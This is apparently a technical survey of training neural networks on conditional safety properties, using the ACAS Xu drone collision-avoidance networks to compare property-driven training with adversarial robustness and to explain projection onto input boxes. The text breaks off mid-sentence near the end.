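# Training neural networks on conditional safety properties over input regions

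## Conditional safety properties and the ACAS Xu networks

A conditional safety property of a neural network requires the output to meet a given condition whenever the input lies in a given region. In a typical example, a collision-avoidance network for drones must not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Engineers write these properties from their knowledge of the task and want them to hold for every input in the region, including inputs that were never tested.

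Verification research checks whether a trained network satisfies such properties, while training research builds them into the learning process so that the network learns to satisfy them. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe these as two parallel pipelines and warn that the version of a property used in training can differ from the version used in verification.

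A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The networks in the field's standard example pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The last layer skips the ReLU and gives the output. Training begins with random weights. A training loss is a formula that turns the network's errors on a batch of examples into one number. The training program calculates how that number changes with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The number of examples is finite, and the loss does not control what the network does on inputs between them.

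A verifier is a program that takes a network, a property and a time limit, then proves that the property holds for every input in a region, returns an input that breaks it, or gives up. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly contest between these programs. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for giving up, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Verification is hard because checking such properties on ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex*. This means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

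### The form of the property

Write f for the network. A conditional property has two parts: a precondition P, which is a test on the input, and a postcondition Q, which is a test on the output. The property is the statement

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

or in words: for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true. The inputs that pass the test P make up the input region. In the simplest case the region is a box, with a fixed lower and upper bound on each input.

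An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so any input outside the region satisfies the property, whatever the network outputs there. A network can therefore satisfy the property and still behave absurdly just outside the region, and a loss that measures only violations of the property provides no training signal about that behaviour. A mistake in the bounds, such as a lower bound larger than the upper one, can also leave the region empty. Every network then satisfies the property, and a verifier will correctly prove it.

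A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. One counterexample refutes the property, but checking any finite number of inputs without finding one does not prove it. Verifiers try to show that no counterexample exists. The contest's file format therefore describes the counterexample, and the verification literature reports "unsatisfiable" when a property holds.

### From lookup tables to 45 networks

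ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) is nearby, ACAS Xu scores five advisories for its own aircraft (the ownship): clear of conflict (COC), which means the ownship need not turn; weak left and weak right, which are turns of 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, which are turns of 3 degrees per second.

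The scores came from a table. The designers modelled an encounter as a decision process, in which each advisory leads to later situations with known probabilities, and computed the scores for a grid of situations by working backwards from the outcomes. The table filled hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that after the grid was thinned by a factor of 180, it still held 120 million situations with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes. The certified computers in older aircraft would need a representation smaller than about 120 megabytes.

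In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a single network to reproduce the table. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as a table lookup. The 2018 work removed the delay by using 45 small networks, only one of which runs at a time. There is one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, τ (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype of these networks, in which each network has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLUs.

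Five quantities remain as inputs to each network. The ranges below are those of the broadest region that Katz and colleagues tested.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
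| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Angles run counterclockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left.

Each network outputs five scores, one for each advisory, and **the lowest score marks the best advisory**. Katz and colleagues use this convention, and it applies throughout the text below. Julian's papers and several later works treat the highest score as best, so "COC is not minimal" in one paper can be the same requirement as "COC is not maximal" in another.

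The training loss of these networks contains no safety property. It penalises differences between the network's scores and the table's asymmetrically, because a small numerical error can swap the best advisory with the second best. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the formula for open-source networks modelled on ACAS Xu. Let e be the network's score minus the table's score, with lower scores being better. An error that lowers the best advisory's score or raises another's is harmless, and its loss is e². For an error in the opposite direction, the loss is 40(e² + |e|) on any of the four other advisories and 160(e² + |e|) on the best one. The factor of four compensates for there being four wrong advisories for each right one. With an earlier asymmetric loss, the single large network kept 90–94% of the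 table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% with plain squared error.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 small networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the situations where the table's answer was clear of conflict, but on only 57–70% of those where it was a turn. Their tables have about 90 million situations for each previous advisory, a much finer grid than the 2018 one, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between editions of the table. Still, an average over all situations hides the lower agreement on turns.

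In simulation, the array of networks did about as well as the table. Over 10 million random encounters, Julian and his co-authors estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.451 in 10,000 with the final networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table. But a simulation only samples encounters, and because the networks compute continuous functions of five variables, many inputs between the samples go untested. This is why there is interest in safety properties that cover whole input regions.

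### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Later work on training often uses the first three, so they are worth stating in full.

Property 1: if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then the score of COC is at most 1,500. (All 45 networks.)

Property 2: under the same precondition, the score of COC is not the highest of the five. (The 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn.)

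Property 3: if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score of COC is not the lowest of the five. (42 networks: all but those for a previous advisory of COC and τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds.)

Properties 1 and 2 describe an intruder more than ten miles away that is far slower than the ownship. In that case, COC should score well, or at least not be the worst choice. Their precondition does not restrict either angle and gives only one bound for each of the other three inputs. Adding the missing bounds from the table above makes the region a box, with ρ from 55,947.691 to 60,760, both angles from −π to π, v_own from 1,145 to 1,200 and v_int from 0 to 60.

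Property 3 describes an intruder directly ahead and approaching head-on. The two aircraft close at 1,900 feet per second or more, so they cover the remaining distance in about a second, too soon for a turn of three degrees per second to change much. The property tests whether the network responds correctly to an obvious danger. It covers fewer encounters than its description suggests, because the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 admits only heading differences near π and excludes those just above −π, which are equally close to head-on.

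The other seven follow. Each network is written as N with two numbers. The first is the position of its previous advisory in the order COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The second is the position of its τ value in the order 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 seconds.

| Property | Precondition | Postcondition | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC is not lowest | the same 42 as property 3 |
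| 5 | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | strong right is lowest | N1,1 |
| 6 | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC is lowest | N1,1 |
| 7 | all five inputs over their full ranges | neither strong turn is lowest | N1,9 |
| 8 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | weak left or COC is lowest | N2,9 |
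| 9 | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | strong left is lowest | N3,3 |
| 10 | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC is lowest | N4,5 |

Nine of the ten regions are boxes. Property 6 covers intruders on either side but not in front, so its region is two separate boxes.

### What the first verification found

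Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, by extending the simplex method, a classical procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. A naive method would try both cases for each of the 300 ReLUs. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it cannot otherwise repair a contradiction, so it never had to nest more than about 70 splits.

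Reluplex checked 171 cases, counting each property once for every network it applies to. It proved 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. Properties 3 and 4 each held on all 42 of their networks, and properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each held on their single network. Proving property 1 on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the verifier timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7, whose region is the entire input space. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and checked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues left a strict guarantee against rounding errors to future work.

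The counterexamples came from properties 2 and 8. Property 8 failed at an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of its 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable, which implies that the property was wrong. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, and property 2 applies only where that advisory was a turn, so COC can score worst even when the intruder is ten miles away. Boniol and colleagues found that the lookup tables also violate properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 for some previous advisories.

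Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *UR4NNV* that Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, found counterexamples to properties 7 and 8, each in under an hour and a half. They also tested properties 3 and 4 on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out, and all three violated both properties. The omission makes sense because these networks cover cases where the aircraft have a minute or more until they lose vertical separation, so COC may be the right advisory even for an intruder dead ahead.

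The ACAS Xu benchmark is still in use. The 2026 competition version has 186 instances because it applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks. Six of the 15 extra cases fail on the original networks, possibly for a good reason. Later ACAS Xu figures therefore depend on which cases were counted. For example, a satisfaction rate for property 3 may cover 42 networks or 45.

### Forbidding an output and prescribing one

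Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each require the network to choose a specific advisory. Properties 2, 3, 4 and 7 rule out certain outcomes, property 8 allows either of two advisories, and property 1 only limits a score. The four that require a specific advisory apply to one network each, so the other 167 of the 171 property-network pairs leave the choice of advisory open.

A network can satisfy properties 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 without using its inputs. If the last layer's weights are all zero and its biases are 0 for weak left, 1 for COC and 2 for the other three advisories, the network gives the same scores for every input. COC is then always below 1,500 and never the highest or lowest score, weak left is always the lowest, and neither strong turn ever is. A drone following this network would turn left continuously, completing a circle every four minutes.

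Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, make the general point with property 3 as their example. In the notation used here its postcondition is

score(COC) > min(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right))

which cuts the five possible advisories down to four and stops there. Whether the drone should turn left or right, gently or hard, has to come from labelled examples, and for ACAS Xu that means the table. So a training method for such properties needs two ingredients, a term for the property and a term for the data, and it has to balance them.

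Leino and colleagues also observe that nine of the ten properties concern only the order of the scores. They leave property 1, which instead sets a fixed threshold of 1,500, out of their framework because they think the exact values mean little. Multiplying all five scores by the same positive number leaves every advisory unchanged but may make property 1 fail.

Satisfying all ten properties would not prove that a network prevents collisions. Julian and Kochenderfer call the properties "only sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time. Each property covers one instant, whereas a collision results from a sequence of advisories, turns and delays. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, similarly object that most verification work on these networks deals with open-loop properties, which cover the network but not the aircraft it steers.

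### One input or two, and where the region comes from

Each of the ten properties can be checked one input at a time. If an encounter lies in the region, the network's output for it either passes or fails. Some desirable properties cannot be checked this way. Katz and colleagues define global robustness roughly as the requirement that, for any two inputs that differ by at most δ in every coordinate, each output score differs by at most ε. Only a pair of inputs can violate this requirement. To check it, they had to place two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and let both inputs range over the whole input space. They managed this only for small networks. Cordeiro and colleagues call such requirements hyper-properties. The competition's older file format could not express a property that applies the same network twice, and Ladner and colleagues report that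 the version released in 2026 was designed to remove that limit.

Local robustness is closer to the ACAS Xu properties. It requires the best advisory to stay the same for every input near a chosen data point. Because that point is fixed, only one input varies, and the requirement fits the form P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), with a small neighbourhood of the point (an epsilon-ball) as its region. Katz and colleagues also tested this on one network, using five arbitrary points and five neighbourhood sizes. The advisory stayed constant at every size around three of the points. Around the other two, it changed within the larger neighbourhoods but not the smaller ones.

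Local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties differ in where the region and the required output come from. In local robustness, both come from the data set. The region is a neighbourhood around a data point, and the required output is the advisory at that point. For the ACAS Xu properties, an engineer set the bounds in advance based on the meaning of the inputs, in feet, radians and feet per second. The box for property 3 therefore does not depend on how many training points it contains.

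## How a conditional property differs from robustness around a data point

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a network locally robust. If the data set contains an image of a handwritten 7, the network should still classify it as a 7 when the brightness of each pixel changes by up to a small amount ε. The only bound to specify is ε, which raises the question of what the bounds in a conditional property add.

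### The two objectives

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the data small:

min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is its label, L is the loss and E is the average over the training examples. Adversarial training replaces the loss at x with the highest loss anywhere in the epsilon-ball around x:

min_θ E[ max { L(f(x′), y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε } ]

This is a min-max problem. The inner maximization finds the highest loss at any input in the ball, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce it. Computing the exact maximum is usually too slow, so training programs approximate it with a search, typically PGD. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is normally the largest change in any one coordinate, which makes the "ball" a cube. The formulation follows *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which also allows other shapes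 by letting the user choose the set S of allowed changes for each data point.

The label y in this formula belongs to x, but the formula applies it to every x′ in the ball.

A conditional property needs a different loss. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, use a satisfaction function, which is zero or more exactly when the output meets the postcondition and negative otherwise. For property 3, ignoring ties, one such function is

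score(COC) − min(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right))

When it is negative, COC has the lowest score and is therefore the network's advisory, and the size of the number shows by how much COC leads. Let v be that lead, or zero if the property holds. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, use a differentiable logic to derive a loss like v from the formula for Q, and they combine it with the ordinary loss. For a fixed box B, their objective becomes

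min_θ ( λ E[ L(f(x), y) ] + (1 − λ) max { v(f(x′)) : x′ in B } )

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Flinkow and colleagues write the second term inside the average because their framework also covers regions that move with the data point. When the box is fixed and the postcondition mentions no data point, the second term has the same value for every example, so it can come out of the average. The training data then affect only the first term.

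### Shape

Flinkow and colleagues argue that cubes work reasonably well for images but that controllers and language models need boxes with a different width in each coordinate. Boxes are more convenient to write down, but rescaling the coordinates turns a box into a cube.

Take a box with lower bounds l and upper bounds u. In coordinate i, its centre is cᵢ = (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2 and its half-width is rᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2. Define new coordinates

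zᵢ = (xᵢ − cᵢ)/rᵢ

Then lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ exactly when −1 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1, so in the new coordinates the box is the epsilon-ball of radius 1 around zero. The network needs only a small change to accept z as its input. If its first layer computes Wx + b, then substituting x = c + Rz, where R is the diagonal matrix of half-widths, gives

W(c + Rz) + b = (WR)z + (Wc + b)

Shifting and scaling each input turns a property over a box into a property over an ℓ∞ ball around the box's centre. The first layer can absorb this change without growing, and the later layers stay as they are. The worst violation over the box equals the worst violation over the ball. For property 3 of the ACAS Xu benchmark, the centre is an intruder 1,650 feet dead ahead, with a relative heading ψ of about 3.12 radians and speeds of 1,090 feet per second for the ownship and 1,080 for the intruder. The box's half-widths are 150 feet in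 distance, 0.06 radians in bearing, 0.021 radians in ψ, 110 feet per second in the ownship's speed and 120 feet per second in the intruder's speed.

Rescaling the inputs to turn a box into a cube has some limits. Property 4 fixes ψ at exactly 0, so one cannot divide by its half-width and must hold ψ constant while rescaling the other four inputs. Each rescaling also works for only one box. The box of property 1 is 16 times as wide as that of property 3 in distance and 151 times as wide in ψ, but only a quarter as wide in each speed, so no single choice of units turns both into cubes. Some regions are not boxes. Boniol and colleagues add an eleventh property for an intruder approaching from behind at a lower speed, with the condition v_int ≤ v_own. This condition gives the region a sloping boundary, which rescaling each coordinate separately cannot remove. Shape therefore matters for regions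 like that, but it adds little beyond convenience for the nine ACAS Xu properties with a single box.

### Location

A robustness property applies to an epsilon-ball centred on a data point, whereas an engineer can place the box for a conditional property anywhere in the input space. Because of this difference, Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) leave robustness around data points out of *SMLE*, their method for training networks with guarantees. One can guarantee a network's behaviour in the balls around a fixed set of examples, but users care about inputs that arrive later, whose distribution is usually unknown. With a property such as "if the intruder is close and head-on, do not advise COC", the whole region is known before training starts.

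Property 3 shows how much this can matter. The table gives the width of its box as a share of each input's full range.

| Input | Full range | Width of the property 3 box | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 60,760 feet | 300 feet | 0.0049 |
| θ | 6.283 radians | 0.12 radians | 0.0191 |
| ψ | 6.283 radians | 0.0416 radians | 0.0066 |
| v_own | 1,100 feet per second | 220 feet per second | 0.2 |
| v_int | 1,200 feet per second | 240 feet per second | 0.2 |

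Multiplying the shares shows that the box fills about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the input volume. The full ranges are those that Katz and colleagues give for property 7. Their property 6 allows ρ up to 62,000 feet, and using that limit would lower the result by only 2%.

The ACAS Xu training data are not public, so researchers often draw their own inputs at random. Leino and colleagues sampled 5,000 points uniformly for each network. Roughly one such data set in 8,000 would contain a point in the property 3 box, and a researcher would have to draw 40 million points to expect one there.

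Adversarial training on such a sample would usually not train the network to satisfy property 3. Even if every ball extended 5% of each input's full range in both directions (3,038 feet either way for distance), none of the 5,000 balls would touch the property's input box in about 85% of the data sets. Training would then compute no loss inside the box, and the network's behaviour there would depend on how it extrapolates from other inputs.

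The lookup tables are different because their grid is uneven. Julian and colleagues thinned the table by removing states where the scores vary smoothly, so the remaining points are closer together where the scores change quickly. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used have 41 values for distance, 39 for each angle and 12 for each speed, or about 9 million points for each value of τ. If those points were placed uniformly at random, the box would contain 0.2 of them on average. An evenly spaced grid with the same counts would put nine there, because one distance (1,519 feet), one value of each angle (0 and π) and three values of each speed fall inside the bounds. Shifting the distance values by 20 feet would leave none. Whether the table has any entry in the box therefore depends on the positions of a few grid lines. Boniol and colleagues found that property 3 holds on all five tables,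 but they checked only grid points, and the check would also succeed if the box contained none.

A conditional property's region can be placed without data, so no data point will expose a mistake in its bounds. In their worked example for property 2, Flinkow and colleagues list 60 feet per second as a lower bound on the intruder's speed, although the property has it as the upper bound. Taken literally, their box contains intruders faster than 60 feet per second instead of slower ones, and it is 19 times as large as it should be. An epsilon-ball cannot be misplaced in this way, because its centre is a real example.

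### Labels and permitted outputs

Now suppose that the data set does contain a point at the centre of the property 3 box, labelled "strong left". Adversarial training with the same 5% balls would require a strong left turn throughout the ball around that point. This ball spans distances from 0 to 4,688 feet and intruder positions from 18 degrees left of the nose to 18 degrees right of it. Only about 0.15% of the ball's volume lies inside the property 3 box. The ball also covers only a quarter of the box, because its range is too narrow for both speeds.

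So the method would require too much outside the box and leave out most of the inside. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when a slow intruder is near and approaching from the left, which suggests that the best turn depends on which side the intruder is on. The method may therefore require the wrong turn when a ball includes both sides, because it applies one label to the whole ball.

Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training*, a tutorial for a language in which engineers write specifications for neural networks, illustrates the same problem with pictures. If the true boundary between two classes runs through a ball, some points in the ball get the wrong label. If two balls with different labels overlap, the same input can get both labels.

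Property 3 needs no label, because its postcondition is a disjunction that any of the four turns satisfies. Flinkow and colleagues consider this typical of controllers, for which engineers want to rule out unsafe actions without prescribing the right one in every situation.

A network can satisfy property 3 and still advise strong left for one encounter and strong right for another that is almost identical. Property 3 cannot exclude such a flip because it constrains each input separately. Adversarial training would discourage the flip around any data point in the area. In a box with no data, training on property 3 will remove COC but leave the choice among the four turns to extrapolation. It therefore makes sense to train for both the conditional property and robustness where data exist.

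### Size

The region in a conditional property can be far larger than the balls used in image work, but the property 3 box is not. Flinkow and colleagues use ε = 0.3 in their experiment on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with pixels that run from 0 to 1. Each pixel can therefore vary over 30% to 60% of its range, while the widest sides of the property 3 box cover 20% of theirs. Volume is a poor basis for this comparison because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even a ball that covers 60% of every pixel's range fills only about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ of the input space.

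Other ACAS Xu regions are much larger. The box for properties 1 and 2 has about 8,000 times the volume of the property 3 box, and property 7 covers the entire input space. An epsilon-ball around an image could not cover the entire input space, because no single label is right for every possible image.

A ball with a fixed label can only grow until it reaches inputs that deserve a different label, whereas a postcondition that rules out one or two outputs can hold across regions where the best output changes many times. In practice, networks fail well before the ball gets that large. The Vehicle tutorial tested a network trained without robustness training on 500 images of clothing. Over four increasing values of ε, the share of images for which a verifier could prove robustness fell from 82.6% to 29.8%, 3.8% and zero.

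The size of the region around a data point that can share its label also depends on the label. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) starts from 2,662,704 ACAS Xu inputs on a grid whose values came from domain experts. It reports a guarantee that the advisory is COC (clear of conflict) everywhere within 0.28 of a certain point, in normalised units. If one unit is an input's full range, that ball is wider than the property 3 box in every coordinate. But Boniol and colleagues observe that COC areas are large and relatively uniform, while the areas that need a turn are narrower and have more complex boundaries. Large balls with a fixed label are therefore most feasible where the advisory is COC.

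### Is this only adversarial training with another set and another loss?

Conditional properties and robustness around a data point can be written as the same kind of optimisation problem. For both, Boetius and colleagues minimise a loss subject to the condition that the satisfaction function is non-negative for every input in a set. They give robustness around data points and the ACAS Xu properties as typical cases where that set is a box. Flinkow and colleagues derive robustness as a special case of their objective, where the region is an epsilon-ball and the postcondition limits the change in output.

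The translation also works in the other direction. If the allowed changes to a data point in the 2017 formulation are all those that move it into the box B, and v replaces L, the inner maximum is the worst violation over B. The weaknesses of adversarial training therefore carry over. The search can miss the worst input, and a low loss does not prove that the property holds throughout the box. Flinkow and colleagues write that loss-based methods provide almost no formal guarantees.

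An existing adversarial training run could not have supplied the information in the conditional property, because the data contain neither the box nor the rule against COC. With a random sample of 5,000 points, no choice of ε fixes this, because small balls around the points miss the box, and balls large enough to reach it apply a point's label to inputs where that label may be wrong.

Adversarial training also uses one loss for both the task and robustness, because the label provides both, whereas the objective for a conditional property has two terms, balanced by a weight λ. If a small violation of the property allows a larger improvement on the data, the weighted sum will favour the violation. Boetius and colleagues avoid this by making the property a constraint that the network's weights must satisfy before performance is considered, although finding such weights is much harder than minimising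 a sum.

Adversarial training can also be seen as a kind of property training. In *Property-driven Training*, Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2021) write several common training methods as logical formulas and find that they target different definitions of robustness. Classification robustness requires the predicted class to stay the same throughout the ball. Standard robustness, the definition that adversarial training corresponds to, limits how far the output may move. The two can give different results on uncertain inputs. Suppose a network gives an image a 51% chance of being a 7, and a slight change to the image lowers this to 49%, so that 9 becomes the top class. This violates classification robustness but satisfies standard robustness with a limit of ten percentage points. If the image is ambiguous, the change of class may even be correct.

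Neither definition implies the other. Casadio and colleagues found that in such cases, training for one definition defends best against attacks that target it. Choosing a loss and an ε therefore means choosing a property, often without writing it down. Writing the property as a formula makes the choice explicit, whether or not the property is defined over boxes.

### Why the precondition must not contain the network

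If the precondition depended on the network, training could satisfy the property by making the precondition false. For example, a network can satisfy "if the network is confident, then its answer is correct" by never being confident, and "if the network advises a strong turn, then the intruder is close" by never advising a strong turn.

Flinkow and colleagues exclude such cases by allowing f to appear in the postcondition Q but not in the precondition P. The box defined by the precondition of property 3 therefore does not depend on the weights, and training can reduce the worst violation only by changing the network's scores inside the box. Some trivial solutions remain, such as a constant network that always advises weak left, and the data term has to penalize them. Methods that learn the region together with the network need another way to stop the region from shrinking to nothing.

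## Input regions and how to project onto them

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search a region for the input that most violates a property. Each round moves the current input a short way in the direction that increases the violation. If the input leaves the region, PGD projects it back by replacing it with the nearest point inside. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines projection for convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. Engineers write preconditions as formulas, so a program must first turn the formula into a set that it can project onto.

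Instead of projecting onto the input region, a search for counterexamples could put the precondition into the loss. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović et al., 2019) explains why this works badly. The search would minimise the sum of two terms, the input's distance from the region and the output's distance from breaking the postcondition. The terms usually differ in size, so a gradient method mostly reduces one of them. With ACAS Xu's units, an input 50 feet outside the region would add 50 to the sum, and one 0.05 radians outside would add 0.05. The DL2 system therefore removes from the formula any condition that describes a convex set with a projection that is fast to compute, such as a ball or a line segment, and leaves the rest in the loss.

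### From a formula to boxes

Flinkow and colleagues translate a precondition into a set of inputs step by step. The smallest formulas are bounds on a single input, l ≤ xᵢ ≤ u, and each becomes a box with these bounds on input i and default bounds on all the others. "And" becomes the intersection of two sets, "or" becomes their union, and "not" becomes the complement of a set. A precondition that no input can satisfy becomes the empty set.

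If the engineer supplies no bounds, they come from the data. The region may then leave out inputs that the formula allows, because they lie outside the range of the data.

The intersection of two boxes is a box, with the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds in each coordinate. Intersecting the three bounds of property 2 with the default input ranges therefore gives one box. Flinkow and colleagues put the limit on the intruder's speed on the wrong side of that box, but the result was not empty, so a check for empty regions would not have caught the mistake.

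A condition that contains "or" can define a region that is not a box. Property 6, for example, requires COC for a distant intruder with θ ≥ 0.7 or θ ≤ −0.7. The smallest box around both parts also contains intruders straight ahead. Training on that box would teach the network to advise COC even for a head-on intruder 12,000 feet away, which could collide in five seconds at top speed.

The program should therefore keep the two boxes separate and run one search in each. This covers the same property, because "if P₁ or P₂, then Q" means the same as "if P₁, then Q, and if P₂, then Q", and the worst violation over the union is the larger of the maxima over the two boxes. A single search could project onto the union by choosing the nearer box, but it would rarely move from one box to the other. From θ = 0.7, it would need a step of more than 0.7 radians to land closer to the other box.

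Negating a condition can also turn one box into a union of several. Property 3 has seven bounds that cut into the input ranges, two each on ρ and θ and one each on ψ, v_own and v_int. An input is outside the region if it breaks any of them, so the complement is a union of seven overlapping boxes. Any formula made of single-input bounds describes a union of boxes, but joining k two-way "or" conditions with "and" can give 2ᵏ of them. The code that Flinkow and colleagues released stores one lower and one upper bound per input for each data point, so a user would have to enter a union as several properties.

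### Clamping into a box

To project a point q onto a box, the program replaces each coordinate by the nearest value between its bounds:

min(max(qᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ)

This is called clamping. It gives the nearest point because the squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate and the bounds on each coordinate do not depend on the others, so each coordinate can be minimized separately. *LP-SparseMAP* (2020) derives the same formula this way.

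Suppose a step takes the search to the encounter (1850, 0.02, 3.05, 990, 900). Clamping into the property 3 box gives:

| Input | Before | Bounds | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (feet) | 1,850 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,800 |
| θ (radians) | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ψ (radians) | 3.05 | 3.10 to π | 3.10 |
| v_own (feet per second) | 990 | 980 to 1,200 | 990 |
| v_int (feet per second) | 900 | 960 to 1,200 | 960 |

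The two values that already satisfied their bounds stay the same. Expressing the coordinates in other units, such as metres or degrees, would not change the result, because the same allowed value would still be nearest.

### Units and step sizes

Units do matter for the step before the projection. A common PGD step moves every coordinate by the same amount, in the direction of the gradient's sign. In the property 3 box, ψ has a width of 0.0416 radians and ρ a width of 300 feet. With a step of 0.004 in every coordinate, the search would need about 75,000 steps to cross the range of ρ. With a step of 30, every step would move ψ to one of its bounds, and the search would never try a value between them.

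For this reason, training programs normalise the inputs first, usually so that each runs from 0 to 1. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* for a drone whose pitch angle varies by less than one radian while its horizontal position varies by 41 metres. One of their verification tools did not support normalised inputs, so they built the conversion into the network as extra layers.

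Dividing by the full range is not enough when the box is small. The property 3 box covers 20% of the range of each speed but only 0.5% of the range of ρ. A normalised step of 0.02, a tenth of the box's width in speed, is 1,215 feet in distance, four times the box's width there. The step should therefore follow the widths of the box:

xᵢ ← clamp(xᵢ + α (uᵢ − lᵢ) sign(gᵢ))

where g is the gradient of the violation and α is a fraction such as 0.1. In the property 3 box this gives steps of 30 feet, 0.012 radians, 0.004 radians, 22 feet per second and 24 feet per second. Property 4 fixes ψ at 0, which gives a width and a step of zero, so the formula needs no exception for it.

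The best fraction α still depends on the network. Flinkow and colleagues use a modified form of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, because plain PGD's success depends strongly on its settings. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) uses AutoPGD for the same reason.

### "The intruder is no faster than the ownship"

A box cannot express the condition v_int ≤ v_own from the eleventh property of Boniol and colleagues, because each side of a box bounds one input by a constant. Any box that contains the speed pairs (300, 300) and (900, 900) also contains the pair v_own = 300, v_int = 900, which violates the condition.

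A single box approximates the condition poorly. Over the full speed ranges, the smallest box around the region is the entire rectangle of speeds, 46% of which is outside the region because the intruder is faster. The largest box inside the region has v_own ≥ 600 and v_int ≤ 600 and covers half of the region. Ten well-chosen boxes arranged like a staircase would cover 92%, but they would require ten searches and still miss many encounters in which the two speeds are nearly equal.

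The exact region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a half-space a·x ≤ b, the nearest point to q is

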